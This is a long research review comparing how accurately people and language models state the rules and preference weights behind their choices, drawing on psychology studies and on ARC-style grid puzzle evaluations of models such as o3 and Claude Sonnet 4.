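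If a model sorts new strings almost perfectly but, with every example in view, can't state a rule that would sort them as well, several explanations are possible. It may be comparing each string with the examples, in which case it has no rule to report and "I looked for similar strings" is the faithful answer. It may have extracted a general pattern that it can't put into words. Or it may be able to put the pattern into words, but only with more working out than the requested answer allows. The same explanations are possible for GPT-4's results on the wudsy task, where it could apparently sort better than several of its stated rules allowed.

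Using the method of Mathews and colleagues, an experimenter could give the model's rule to a fresh copy of the same model, without the examples, and compare how well the two sort new strings. The copy has the same vocabulary and the same ability to follow instructions, so less should get lost than when one person instructs another. If the copy did worse, the experimenter could ask the original for familiar letter pairs, typical beginnings and exceptions, and pass those on as well. Only a gap that remained after this questioning would be good evidence of knowledge the model couldn't state. A complete list of the examples should not count as a statement of the rule, because it would put the copy in the same position as the original.

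Fine-tuned models are closer to Reber's participants, because experimenters can remove the training examples before questioning the model. The people who learned "wudsy" were more like a model with the examples in its prompt, since they knew there was a rule to find and could still see the examples when they described it. The difficulty of describing a grammar learned by memorising strings therefore doesn't explain their vague answers well.

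## What closer questioning and payment change in people's reports

Nobody asked the people who learned "wudsy" follow-up questions or rewarded them for describing their rules precisely. Psychologists have spent decades studying how much such questions matter, but they know much less about the effect of rewards.

### Asking people to explain themselves

Much of the doubt about people's accounts of themselves goes back to Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), a review of experiments in which people failed to explain their own behaviour. Some had not noticed what influenced them, and some had not noticed their own response. Others noticed both but missed the connection, like the shoppers who denied that the position of the stockings had affected their choice. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind such choices and,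 when asked to explain them, offer whatever cause seems plausible.

Under the theory, many explanations would still be correct, because the plausible cause is often the real one. Few shoppers would think of position as a reason for liking a pair of stockings, but anyone might think of shape as a reason for calling an object wudsy. So the theory doesn't imply that people will describe rules badly.

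The psychologists Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had not defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. Without a definition, it is hard to say what would refute the claim, because a defender can attribute every correct report to a good guess. Smith and Miller also argued that several of the supporting studies had used the wrong statistical tests. They reanalysed one study, in which people judged a job applicant, and found clear evidence that participants had access to what had influenced them.

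Averages can easily hide people's access to what influenced their judgments. Suppose that reading about an applicant's car accident makes half the participants like her more and the other half like her less by the same amount. The average rating doesn't change, so an experimenter who looks only at averages will conclude that the accident had no effect and will wrongly reject the reports of all the participants who say it influenced them.

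Smith and Miller recommended asking when people have access to their mental processes, rather than whether they do. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon gave an influential answer in 1980. They argued that people can report what they are attending to and can recall it for a short while afterwards. Reports should therefore be fairly trustworthy when people think aloud during a task or describe a particular choice immediately after making it. They should be less trustworthy when the experimenter asks for something the person never had in mind, such as a general reason for dozens of earlier choices, because the person then has to infer an answer.

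When asked what "wudsy" means, someone who has been consciously applying a rule can report it, but anyone else has to generalise on the spot. Asking "What did you look at in that last triangle?" would be safer, but the answer, perhaps "its shape", isn't a rule. An experimenter who wants a complete rule may have to accept an answer that mixes memory with inference.

### A short interview and a long one

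In experiments on verbal conditioning, where an experimenter's approval changes what people say, the number of questions asked afterward can greatly affect what participants report. Typically, participants make up sentences that each begin with a pronoun they choose, and the experimenter says "good" whenever a sentence begins with "I" or "we". Many participants start using those pronouns more often. Some early experimenters asked a few general questions at the end, heard little about pronouns and concluded that people had learned without knowing it.

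In 1961 the psychologist S. M. Levin compared a brief interview with an extended one as tests of whether people were aware of the connection. People whom the brief interview classed as unaware had still learned. The extended interview identified more people as aware, and those it still classed as unaware showed no reliable sign of learning. The same behaviour could therefore count as evidence for or against learning without awareness, depending on when the interviewer stopped.

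A long interview can also give people ideas they didn't have during the task. Someone who is asked "Did you notice when I said 'good'?" may think back, remember saying "I" a lot and make the connection for the first time. The people whose behaviour had changed most would find this easiest, because they had heard "good" most often after "I". The results could then look like Levin's even if nobody had known about the connection during the task. To check this, researchers could show other people a recording of each session and give them the same long interview. If these viewers made the connection as often as the participants did, the participants could also have made it during the interview.

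People can also earn approval with a wrong idea. If the experimenter approves of plural nouns, someone who thinks the experimenter wants the names of jewels will still earn approval by saying "rubies" and "emeralds". An interviewer who asks only about plurals will class this person as unaware, but will find out what the person was doing by asking for every guess, including the abandoned ones.

### Predicting the weather from cards

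A similar dispute arose over the weather prediction task, which has richer data. *What Is the Weather Prediction Task Good for?* (Bochud-Fragnière, Banta Lavenex and Lavenex, 2022) describes the original version. People see one, two or three of four tarot cards, predict rain or sunshine, and then learn what the weather was. One card goes with rain 75% of the time and another goes with sunshine 75% of the time. The other two each go with one outcome only 57% of the time. People's predictions improve from chance to 70–80% correct, according to *Self-insight in probabilistic categorization* (Kemény, 2014).

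Researchers designed the task to produce learning that people could not describe, and early results seemed to show that it did. People with amnesia at first learned about as well as healthy people but did very badly on questions afterwards. People with Parkinson's disease answered the questions normally but predicted the weather no better than chance, especially early on. However, the questions included how many different cards there had been, and someone can forget that and still know which card means rain. Kemény cites later work in which people with amnesia could say something about how the cards related to the weather.

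In 2002 Mark Gluck, Daphna Shohamy and Catherine Myers compared people's accounts of their strategies with their predictions. They considered four strategies that participants had described. One was to weigh all the cards, and another was to learn what each card meant on its own and guess when several appeared. The third relied on a single strong card, and the fourth on a single weak card. The researchers assigned 59 of 60 participants to the strategy that best fitted their predictions. Most participants couldn't report a strategy, and those who did were unlikely to name the one that fitted.

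This looks like poor self-knowledge, but the fitted strategies could also have been wrong. In *Self-insight research as (double) model recovery*, Rakow (2014) points out that researchers have to recover two policies, one from a person's behaviour and one from the person's description. An error in recovering either one can produce a mismatch.

The method that Gluck and colleagues introduced gives each strategy a score:

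score = Σ (expected "sun" answers − actual "sun" answers)² / Σ (times shown)².

The sums run over the 14 possible combinations of cards, and a score below 0.1 counts as a fit. With the 100 trials that Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues used, someone who tossed a coin for every prediction would score about 0.09 on average for the strategy of learning single cards and guessing the rest. The method would therefore often assign that strategy, which was also the most common in the 2002 results, to someone who had none. A participant who truthfully said "I was just guessing" would then appear to lack insight. Other researchers have made the same complaint about how the 2002 study classified people who answered at random.

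Strategies are also hard to tell apart because they often lead to the same predictions. Bochud-Fragnière and colleagues replaced the cards with cartoon sea animals, which preferred to play in the sun or the snow, and made the strong animals right 80% of the time. Someone who watched for one strong animal, answering "snow" if it was there and "sun" if it wasn't, would match the outcome on 80 of the 100 trials. Someone who weighed all four animals perfectly would match it on only about 84. The two strategies would give the same answer on 83 of the 93 trials that had a best answer.

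When the researchers examined each combination of animals separately, most of their 22 adult participants seemed to rely first on the two strong animals and only then on the weak ones. The weak animals made no difference when both strong ones appeared and predicted opposite outcomes. Gluck's four strategies did not include this one, so a person who described it accurately would have matched none of them.

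Lagnado, Newell and colleagues (2006), in *Insight and strategy in multiple-cue learning*, asked more specific questions. As Kemény describes the experiments, participants rated how well each card predicted the weather and how important it was in their own predictions, after each block of trials in one experiment and after every trial in another. They recognised the strong cards very early and soon rated them as highly important, while they learned the weak cards later and rated them as less important. Lagnado and colleagues concluded that people had accurate knowledge of both the task and their own judgements. They also suggested that people only appear to use crude strategies, because they are still gradually learning how the cards relate to the weather.

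The two studies asked for different things, so timing can't explain the whole difference between their results. Rating four cards is much easier than describing a strategy. Ratings also contain less information than a rule. If people learning "wudsy" rated how much color, shape and size mattered, the rules "circle and blue" and "circle or blue" could get identical ratings, with color and shape high and size at zero. Someone could give perfect ratings and still be unable to state the rule.

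The importance ratings may not require introspection either. Someone who knows that a card is a good predictor may just assume that they relied on it. People who relied on a weak card or overlooked a strong one offer a better test. If their ratings matched how they had used the cards rather than how well the cards predicted, they would be reporting something about themselves.

Kemény asked 57 children, who were nearly ten years old on average, to say after each of 200 predictions whether they had guessed, used intuition, thought they knew the answer, remembered it or knew the rule. For about half of them, the outcomes were random. In the last 50 trials, the other children did better than chance when they claimed to remember the answer or know the rule, but not reliably when they said they had guessed or used intuition. Kemény concluded that children, like adults, mostly rely on knowledge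 they are aware of.

This result calls for caution, partly because the analysis covers only 32 of the 57 children. The rest did not use every class of answer in both the first and last blocks. Children with random outcomes claimed to remember or know the rule about as often as the others, with no significant difference, so a child's claim to know the rule was poor evidence that there was one. Only 15 children remained in the group that had something to learn, so the analysis could easily have missed a small amount of knowledge behind their "guesses".

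Newell and Shanks (2014) reviewed a wider set of tasks in *Unconscious influences on decision making* and blamed inflated claims about the unconscious partly on inadequate tests of awareness. The weather task supports that criticism. People's poor accounts of their strategies were weak evidence that they lacked insight, because the researchers' method could mistake guessing for a strategy. But the ratings show only that people know which cards matter. To state a logical rule, they would also have to say how the features combine.

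### Whether the questions teach the answer

Repeated ratings draw attention to the cards, so they could create the insight they are meant to measure. This worry is serious because people who reported their expectations while watching pairs of pictures later seemed aware of far more pairings than people who only watched.

In the weather task, Lagnado and colleagues found good insight whether they asked people after every trial or only after each block, so insight doesn't require constant questioning. People might still learn what to look for from a few rounds of ratings. In Kemény's study, children did not claim to remember or know the rule reliably more often in the last 50 trials than in the first 50. If being asked 150 times had taught them much, one might expect more such claims. But children in both groups answered the question after every trial, so we can't tell from this study how they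 would have learned without it.

Some researchers avoid the problem by delaying their questions. In *Evidence for rule versus exemplar learning strategies as stable individual differences*, participants finished all their sorting tasks before answering questions about how they had learned, so that reflecting on one task couldn't affect their strategy in the next. The questions also make it easy for people to admit that they memorised examples. Participants placed themselves on a seven-point scale, from trying to learn individual items to trying to develop a rule, and those who had looked for a perfect rule without finding one gave their best attempt. The disadvantage of waiting is that people may forget what they were thinking, as Ericsson and Simon warned.

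An experimenter can avoid both problems by asking each person only once, at different points for different people. In the wudsy task, one group could describe the rule after set 5, another after set 10 and a third after set 25, so no earlier question would affect anyone's answer. If people who answered after set 5 then labelled later sets no better than those who had not yet answered, being asked probably hadn't taught them much. Piantadosi and colleagues asked everyone at all three points, so their data don't allow this comparison.

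### What the reward is for

Paying people might make them answer more carefully, but the effect should depend on what they are paid for. The learner who sorted on a hunch that small things are wudsy later looked over the right answers and saw that the rule was "not a circle". If she is paid only for correct labels, she has no reason to describe anything carefully. If she is paid for stating the correct rule, she should write "not a circle", although she never sorted that way. If she is paid when a stranger can reproduce her own labels from her description, she should write "small".

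Paying people for stating the correct rule could raise the match rate while making their reports less faithful. They would look harder at the examples before answering, and some would find a rule they had not been using. Paying them for stating a rule that reproduces their own labels encourages them to describe what they did, even if it was wrong.

Writing for a stranger may also make people more precise, without any change in pay. In 2022 Samuel Acquaviva and colleagues had people do this with grid puzzles, in which a few pairs of colored grids illustrate a hidden transformation. Describers saw the example pairs and wrote instructions. Builders saw only the instructions and a new grid, and had to produce the right output. For 88% of the puzzles, at least one description led a builder to the right answer.

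This figure counts a puzzle as a success if at least one of several people's descriptions worked, so it is not a match rate. If each description had a 50% chance of working, at least one of three would work 87.5% of the time. The study still shows that people can put most rules of this kind into usable words. It was meant to collect instructions rather than compare rewards, so it doesn't estimate what more money would add.

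### Paying for a description that works

Arrieta and Nielsen (2024), in *Procedural Decision-Making In The Face Of Complexity*, rewarded people for descriptions that others could use. They recruited 1,508 people to choose between two lotteries 25 times. Each lottery had two, three or ten possible prizes, depending on the participant's group. Participants could use buttons to reveal further facts, such as a lottery's average payout or its smallest prize. At a random point from the tenth choice on, they had to write a message telling another person how they had made their last five choices.

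The other person then tried to guess those choices, and both earned $5 if one randomly picked guess was right. The writers could not look back at the lotteries while they wrote. They also knew that the reader would see the choices in a different order and with the lotteries relabelled, so listing answers would not help. The request came as a surprise, so nobody had a reason to choose in a way that would be easy to describe.

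Other people guessed the same choices without a message. The results below leave out the more obvious choices, on which most participants agreed.

| Possible prizes per lottery | Correct guesses without the message | Gain from the message | Gain in the share of writers whose choices the reader guessed perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 54% | 2.5 points | 2.1 points |
| 3 | 56% | 4.6 points | 8.0 points |
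| 10 | 53% | 12.0 points | 14.2 points |

Messages helped most when the lotteries were most complicated. Arrieta and Nielsen think that people use step-by-step procedures more often when choices become complex, and that procedures are easier to describe. In support of this, people who said they had developed a rule or procedure were more likely to have all their choices guessed correctly.

Another explanation is that people use the same process throughout but become more aware of it when the choice is hard. Arrieta and Nielsen reject this because people's choices differed between the groups. For example, 19% of people with two-prize lotteries chose a clearly inferior lottery at least once, compared with 48% of those with ten-prize lotteries. This argument isn't convincing, because someone using the same process could easily make more mistakes with ten prizes to consider than with two.

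About 65% of guesses in the ten-prize group were correct, but people don't reproduce their own choices perfectly either. Two of the 25 choices were repeats, and 39% of people in this group contradicted themselves on at least one. If the two repeats were independent, people made the same choice again about 78% of the time. The message would then have closed roughly half the gap between how often a stranger guesses correctly without it and how often choosers repeat their own choice. For two-prize lotteries, the same calculation gives only about 12%. The real shares are probably somewhat higher, because the repeats included easy choices, on which people should be more consistent.

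The reward for writing well was small. A 12-percentage-point gain in the chance of a $5 bonus is worth 60 cents on average, and a 2.5-point gain is worth about 12 cents. Everyone in the lottery experiment had the same offer, so the results can't show whether people would have written worse messages with no bonus or better ones with a $50 bonus.

Arrieta and Nielsen take their results as evidence that people are aware of the procedures they use, contrary to Nisbett and Wilson. They point out that much of the earlier evidence came from people who failed to mention an influence the researchers had manipulated, whereas their own manipulation was not meant to be subtle. Earlier researchers also tended to ask people why they had done something, while Arrieta and Nielsen asked how. "How" seems the better question for a rule report because the answer is a method rather than a cause.

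But a description can help a stranger predict someone's choices without being faithful to how that person made them. Someone who chose by feel might remember mostly taking the safer lottery and write "I pick the one with the higher minimum". The stranger would predict their choices well, even though the writer had never compared minimums. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) make a similar objection to a method that translates a language model's internal activations into English and then reconstructs them from the English. A sentence may contain enough information to identify an internal state and still be wrong about what that state does.

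An experimenter could test for privileged access by comparing the chooser's message with one from a third person who has seen the same five choices. For a fair test, readers should guess new choices by the same chooser, because the third person could otherwise tailor their message to the original five.

### When rewards get in the way

Rewards can also discourage the exploration that people need to find a rule. Schwartz (1982), in *Reinforcement-Induced Behavioral Stereotypy*, ran seven experiments with 115 undergraduates, who earned rewards by pressing two keys four times each. There are 70 ways to order these presses. Even when any order earned a reward, the students settled into repeating particular sequences. Students told to discover the rule behind the rewards did not develop this habit. But students who had first spent time earning rewards for successful sequences were worse at discovering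 rules later, whether or not the rewards continued.

Suppose the rule is that a sequence must begin with two left presses, as 15 of the 70 sequences do. A student who presses left four times and then right four times will succeed every time but learn very little, because that sequence would also succeed if the rule required only one left press at the start. To tell these rules apart, the student has to begin with left and then right and risk earning nothing, so a student who wants the reward has a reason to avoid that test.

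*The Experimental Synthesis Of Behavior* (Schwartz, 1988) describes four experiments in which past rewards for particular patterns could harm performance even on substantially different tasks. However, *Reinforcement, stereotypy, and rule discovery* (Steele, Hayes and Brownstein, 1990) compared students who had earned rewards for pressing particular sequences with students whose rewards did not depend on what they pressed. According to Behaviorist Book Club's summary, earlier rewards neither helped nor hurt rule discovery, and students became more repetitive simply through repeating the task. It is therefore uncertain how general the harm is.

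Payment should do less harm in the wudsy task. Learners see the right labels for every set whatever they answer, so they don't have to give up a reward to get information. Payment is more likely to interfere in games like Zendo, where players choose which scenes to test. If players earned money for each scene that followed the rule, they would have a reason to keep building variations on one that had already worked. Bramley and colleagues avoided this by paying the bonus for predictions made after testing ended.

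None of these experiments varied the payment for stating a logical rule while keeping the rule, the examples and the question the same, so the size of payment's effect is unknown. The lottery study shows that rewarded descriptions can be useful, but not that the reward made them useful. Schwartz's experiments rewarded key presses rather than statements.

An experiment that measured the effect would need to control when people heard about the money. If they knew from the start that a correct rule would earn a bonus, they might study the examples more carefully and learn more. If they found out only after labelling the last set, the bonus could still make them look back over the examples, but it couldn't change their labels. Comparing both groups with an unpaid group would show how much of any improvement came before the request for a rule and how much came after. The experiment would need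 about 170 people in each group, each describing one rule, to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the match rate from 45% to 60%.

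## Grid puzzles: human and model rules scored on one scale

*HERO'S JOURNEY* compared models' stated rules with those of only seven people. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) made a much larger comparison using grid puzzles in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*. They had three language models solve the puzzles and state the rules, then graded these rules alongside ones that people had written in an earlier experiment. They first posted the study in October 2025 under another title. The figures here come from the revised version of October 2026 unless otherwise stated.

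### The puzzles and the grades

Each puzzle has a few pairs of colored grids, here called demonstrations, that illustrate a hidden rule. The solver has to apply the rule to a new grid, as in the puzzles that describers explained to builders. In *The ConceptARC Benchmark*, Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell (2023) made ten puzzles for each of 16 concepts, such as "copy" or "inside and outside". They meant the puzzles to be fairly easy for people. Each puzzle has three test grids, which makes 480 tasks.

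Beger and colleagues graded rules from OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They read each rule and gave it one of three grades:

- Intended: the rule fits the demonstrations and captures the concept the designers had in mind.
- Unintended: the rule fits the demonstrations but misses that concept.
- Incorrect: the rule does not fit the demonstrations.

In one puzzle, several shapes overlap, and the intended rule is to find the one at the bottom. A person who sees the shapes as a pile can state that rule. Claude Sonnet 4 instead used density, a measure of how much of a shape's area its color fills, to estimate which shape was the most covered.

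A simplified version shows why both rules can work. Suppose each demonstration has two 4×4 squares, and the upper one hides a 2×2 corner of the lower one. The lower square shows 12 of its 16 cells (75%) and the upper one shows all 16, so the least dense square is always at the bottom. If a third square covers a 3×3 corner of the upper one, that square becomes the middle one and shows only seven cells (44%), while the bottom one still shows 12. Under the density rule, the answer is then the middle square.

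In a puzzle about horizontal and vertical shapes, o3 missed the role of orientation and checked whether the grid contained a blue cell. That check gave the right answer for the grid it was solving, but not for the puzzle's other test grids.

### Good grids with unintended rules

The model o3 solved 77.1% of the tasks when given the grids as text and a medium amount of reasoning. People solved 73% on their first attempt. In the main comparison of rules, the models could also run Python code, and o3 solved 75.6%.

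| | Correct grids | Intended rule | Unintended rule | Incorrect rule | Not classified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 72.7% | 20.9% | 6.3% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 80.3% | 9.5% | 9.1% | 1.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 72.4% | 19.7% | 7.9% | 0% |
| People | 73% | 74.0% | 3.2% | 4.1% | 18.8% |

The last four columns cover only rules that accompanied correct grids. About 27% of o3's correct grids came with an unintended or incorrect rule, compared with 7% of people's. In the first version of the study, these figures were 28% and 8%.

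Almost all of that gap comes from unintended rules. If we leave out the rules that the graders couldn't classify, people gave an incorrect rule for 5.0% of the tasks they solved, close to o3's 6.3%. So there is little sign that either was much worse than the other at describing a solution that worked.

Grades for individual tasks are much less stable than these averages. Beger and colleagues ran the models three times on 48 of the tasks, with text input and no Python. o3's answers were all right or all wrong on 81% of these tasks, but its rules got the same grade all three times on only 54%. Inconsistent grading may explain some of this variation.

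### Intended does not mean equivalent

In the two-square version of the stacking puzzle, the density rule and the intended rule both have a likelihood of 100%, so a solver can't use the demonstrations to choose between them and has to guess which one the designer meant. People have an advantage in this because Moskvichev and colleagues designed the puzzles using their own intuitions about basic human concepts.

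The density rule is not truth-equivalent to the intended one, because the two disagree once there are three squares. But a truth-equivalent rule could still get the lower grade. Beger and colleagues include searching for a path to the edge of the grid through neighbouring cells among the models' unintended abstractions. If a puzzle asks which cells are outside a closed outline, a cell is outside exactly when such a path exists from it without crossing the outline. A model that described this search would be right about every possible grid, yet a grader looking for the word or idea "outside" might call its rule unintended.

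The grades therefore partly measure whether a rule uses the concept a person would use. This matters if people need to understand the model's explanation, but it is separate from whether the rule is right. A study of match rates would instead test each rule on many new grids.

Someone must still decide how far the rule extends. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) describes two programs that other researchers wrote to produce new examples of an older puzzle. The puzzle's demonstrations are 3×3 grids in which the position of a gray cell determines the color of its row. One program keeps to 3×3 grids. The other makes wider grids, divides each row into three regions and colors the row according to which region contains the odd cell. Both programs fit the demonstrations. When newer models wrote the rules of such puzzles as programs, only about 3% of the programs passed on examples from the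 broader set. The failures are weak evidence that the models misunderstood the demonstrations, which did not require the broader rule.

### Text, images, effort and tools

People saw the grids as images. The models got them either as images or as text with a number for each color. The next table gives o3's results in every setting. All percentages are out of the full 480 tasks, including those o3 didn't solve.

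| o3 setting | Text: correct grids | Text: intended rules | Text: unintended rules | Images: correct grids | Images: intended rules | Images: unintended rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 68.3% | 54% | 21% | 6.5% | 32% | 5% |
| Medium effort | 77.1% | 55% | 28% | 5.6% | 30% | 6% |
| Low effort, Python | 67.9% | 48% | 28% | 18.2% | 38% | 10% |
| Medium effort, Python | 75.6% | 57% | 29% | 29.2% | 40% | 19% |

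More effort improved o3's grids when the model worked from text, but affected its rules inconsistently. Nearly all of the gain was in unintended rules without Python, but in intended rules with it. This difference may not mean much, because each setting had only one run and grades varied considerably between runs.

Switching from text to images hurt o3's grids far more than its rules. At medium effort without Python, its grid accuracy fell from 77.1% to 5.6%, while its share of intended rules fell from 55% to 30%. Even when o3 stated the intended rule, it got the grid wrong about 90% of the time with images, compared with about 3% with text. Grid accuracy alone would therefore greatly understate how often o3 found the intended rule in the image puzzles.

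In *Think Visually, Reason Textually*, Zhang, Zang and colleagues (2025) used 400 older puzzles of the same type to test finding a rule separately from applying it. They first had models extract rules from text or from images, then apply both sets of rules to puzzles shown as text. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 42.5% of the puzzles with its rules from text and 45.5% with its rules from images. When it applied the same image-derived rules to puzzles shown as images, its accuracy fell to 25.0%. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 showed the same pattern.

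This is good evidence that models have trouble carrying out rules on images. It is weaker evidence that images help them find rules, because the models saw the demonstrations again as text when they applied a rule. They could have corrected a poor rule at that point, or benefited from seeing both formats. The graders in the Beger study found fewer intended rules with images than with text.

Text has a drawback too, because it lets models use shortcuts that people looking at a picture don't have. For example, green is coded as 3 and red as 2, so a rule can treat green as "greater" than red. At medium effort without Python, about 16% of o3's fitting rules from images were unintended, compared with 34% from text. With Python, which may have let o3 convert the images back into cells, the share for images rose to 32%. Reading a grid as separate cells therefore seems to encourage unintended rules.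 But the image share without Python may also have been lower because o3 found fitting rules mostly for the easier puzzles in that condition.

Beger and colleagues also replaced the color numbers with symbols such as "?" and "&". This lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy on the older puzzles from 77% to 63% in one run and from 81% to 67% in another. They suspect the model overfit to the numbers in training. The symbols may also be harder to read as a grid.

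None of the formats makes the comparison fully fair. Images give people and models the same input, but a model's poor grids are then largely due to trouble placing cells. Text avoids that trouble but introduces the shortcuts. For comparing stated rules, images without Python are probably closest to what people had. In that setting, o3 stated the intended rule for less than a third of the tasks.

### The missing human rules

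Moskvichev and colleagues gave people three attempts at each task and asked for a description only if they solved it, so there are no human rules for the 27% of cases that the comparison counts as wrong. The graders also couldn't classify 18.8% of the rules for solved tasks, because those rules were missing, unresponsive or unclear. Moskvichev and colleagues had already excluded 55 of the original 482 participants for giving empty or nonsensical explanations, such as "Nice".

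The missing rules could change the human rate considerably. People stated the intended rule for 74.0% of the tasks they solved if none of the unclassified rules were intended, and for 92.8% if all of them were. The lower figure is just above o3's 72.7%. Over all tasks, including the unsolved ones, the human rate could be from 54% to 95%, a range that includes o3's 57% with text and Python.

The bottom of the range is unlikely, though. Even if nobody who failed a task had the intended rule in mind, people would be ahead of o3 if about a quarter of their unclassified rules were intended. Some people who failed probably did have the intended rule in mind, since Moskvichev and colleagues found many near misses among people's wrong grids. One person correctly copied an object into a rectangle but deleted the original, and another extended a line to the edge of the grid but also filled out the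 shape it came from. Other wrong grids contained careless slips or suggested that the person had given up.

*Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* uses the older puzzles to give some idea of the remaining failures. It reconstructed a rule for about half of the wrong human grids it examined. Of these, 20.9% came from a rule that fitted some of the demonstrations, and only 1.7% from one that fitted all of them. In the main text setting, 52% of o3's wrong grids came with a stated rule that was unintended but fitted the demonstrations. The methods may explain much of this gap between people and models, because when the same study reconstructed rules from models' wrong grids, it also found few that fitted every demonstration, at most 6.7% for any model on the tasks it compared.

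It would be better to ask people for their rules before they know whether they are right. LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024), in *H-ARC*, did this with 1,729 people on 800 of the older puzzles. Participants described their solution after their first attempt and before any feedback. Those whose first attempt was wrong wrote a second description when they succeeded or ran out of attempts. Grading these descriptions on the three-grade scale would show what people believed when they failed.

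The descriptions might still be vague, because the bonus didn't reward precision. LeGris and colleagues offered $1 for solving a randomly chosen task and describing the solution adequately, but they accepted any relevant description that was at least one complete sentence.

### What people and models were asked

Models and people were also asked for different things. The models had to find "the common rule" behind the demonstrations and return it with a grid, without feedback. People described their solution after learning that it was correct, and Moskvichev and colleagues call these descriptions instructions for solving a given test grid. Some people mentioned the buttons they had pressed. Someone explaining how to solve one grid may leave out a condition that matters only for others, which would make an intended rule look vague or incomplete.

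Other differences favored people. They knew that the solution they were describing had worked, and each did about 17 tasks in a row, including three of the simplest the designers could make. Doing these tasks in a row may have taught them what kind of rule to expect. The models answered each task separately. No one has measured the net effect of these differences, so the gap between 7% and 27% shouldn't be taken as a measure of how much people and models differ in their ability to report rules.

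### When the rule and the grid agree

In the first version of their study, Beger and colleagues wrote that the models' grids generally seemed to match the stated rules, though they hadn't yet measured how often. This can't be true of o3 when it worked with images, because it often stated the intended rule but drew a wrong grid. If the match is as close as it seemed for puzzles given as text, the models could usually carry out the rules they stated and weren't just adding a plausible sentence to an unrelated answer.

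Even a close match wouldn't show that the rule produced the grid. The requested format put the rule first, so a model could follow what it had just written, as GPT-4 could when it labelled objects. These models also reason before they answer, so they could have worked out the grid first and then looked for a rule to fit it. One grid often fits several rules. When a test grid has only two overlapping squares, "at the bottom" and "least dense" both pick the same square, so agreement doesn't show which rule the model used. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that the stated rules may not be faithful.

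*PotARCin* uses separate conversations so that writing the rule first can't affect a model's other answers. Five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, wrote each rule as a program. In other conversations, they judged whether new examples followed the rule, made their own examples and worked backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid. When a model's program was correct but one of these other answers was wrong, the program and that answer agreed only 21.1% of the time.

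That figure is less bad than it sounds, because a correct program should nearly always contradict a wrong answer. The models might have been applying some other rule that also fitted the demonstrations, but then their programs should have agreed with their "wrong" answers, so this can explain at most about a fifth of the mistakes. In the rest, the model wrote a correct rule in one conversation and broke it in another. It may have been using a different rule when it gave the wrong answer, or it may have had the right rule and applied it incorrectly, as people seem to do in their near misses.

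## Choice weights: one self-report test for people and models

In rule-learning tasks the experimenter decides which rule is right, so someone who truthfully describes a mistaken rule scores badly. Studies of choice avoid this by comparing the report with the reporter's own behaviour. A person or model chooses between options that differ in several ways, such as homes to rent, and says how much each feature mattered. Researchers then estimate from the choices how much each feature did matter and score the report against that estimate, so an accurate report scores well even if the preference is strange.

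### How choices reveal weights

Suppose a renter cares only about size and quiet, each scored from 0 to 1, and values a home like this:

value = 0.8 × size + 0.4 × quiet.

Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for quiet, so it is worth 0.80. Home B scores 0.5 for size and 0.9 for quiet, so it is worth 0.76, and the renter takes A. From this choice alone, a researcher can infer that an extra 0.4 of size outweighed a loss of 0.7 of quiet, so size must count at least 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 times as much as quiet. In a second pair, one home is only 0.3 larger and again 0.7 less quiet, and the renter turns it down, so size must count at most 0.7 / 0.3 = 2.33 times as much. The true ratio is 2, so the renter would be accurate in saying "size matters about twice as much" and wrong to say "I care about them equally."

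Real choosers are less consistent, so researchers usually fit a logistic regression, which finds the weights that make the observed choices most probable:

P(choose A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + …)).

Here *d*₁ is the difference between the two options on the first attribute and *w*₁ is its weight.

Researchers often score reports by their correlation with the estimated weights. This requires more than two attributes, because two points always lie on a line. Adding a constant to all of a person's answers also doesn't change the correlation. Someone with weights of 60, 20 and −20 who reports 100, 80 and 60 gets a perfect correlation, even though they claim to like the third attribute and actually avoid it.

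### People choosing homes and films

In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) ran three studies of this kind, with about 240 people in each after exclusions. Participants made 100 choices, between imaginary homes in two studies and between real films in the third. Every option had nine attributes, such as kitchen quality or nearby traffic. The researchers told participants to pay attention to how they were choosing, but didn't tell them they would have to report it. Afterwards, participants rated how much they had cared about each attribute and answered separate questions about which direction they preferred.

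The researchers allowed for three shortcuts that people might take: using a single attribute, weighing everything they care about equally, or noticing which option is better on each attribute but not by how much. Only 40% of participants seemed to use the full weighted sum. If the researchers had assumed that everyone did, they would have marked some truthful reports as wrong, as may have happened in the weather prediction task.

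The average correlation between a person's reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. About half of the people choosing homes relied on one attribute, which is easy to report, but excluding everyone who did so lowered the averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. The average error was small, between 0.12 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the limitation described above doesn't fully explain the high correlations.

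People knew less about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly reported which shortcuts they had used, compared with 17% expected by chance. Morris and colleagues asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, they guessed a correlation of 0.44 for the weights, which was far too low, but their average guess for the shortcuts was almost exactly right. Stating a logical rule depends on knowing how features combine, so the strong result for weights is only partly encouraging for rule reports.

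Farber (2026), a student thesis on food choices, found much less self-knowledge. Only 12.9% of 471 participants gave their top ranking to the attribute that seemed to matter most in their choices, barely more than the one in nine expected by chance. But each person made only 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Morris and colleagues had concluded from simulations that they needed far more choices than that to estimate one person's weights, so many of the mismatches may come from poor estimates.

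### Observers who saw the same choices

Participants could have worked out their weights by remembering what they chose. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each of about 420 other people one participant's choices and asked them to estimate that participant's weights. These observers earned a bonus for accuracy and the choosers did not, but the choosers' average correlation was still higher, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. That puts the observers at about 0.63 and 0.32.

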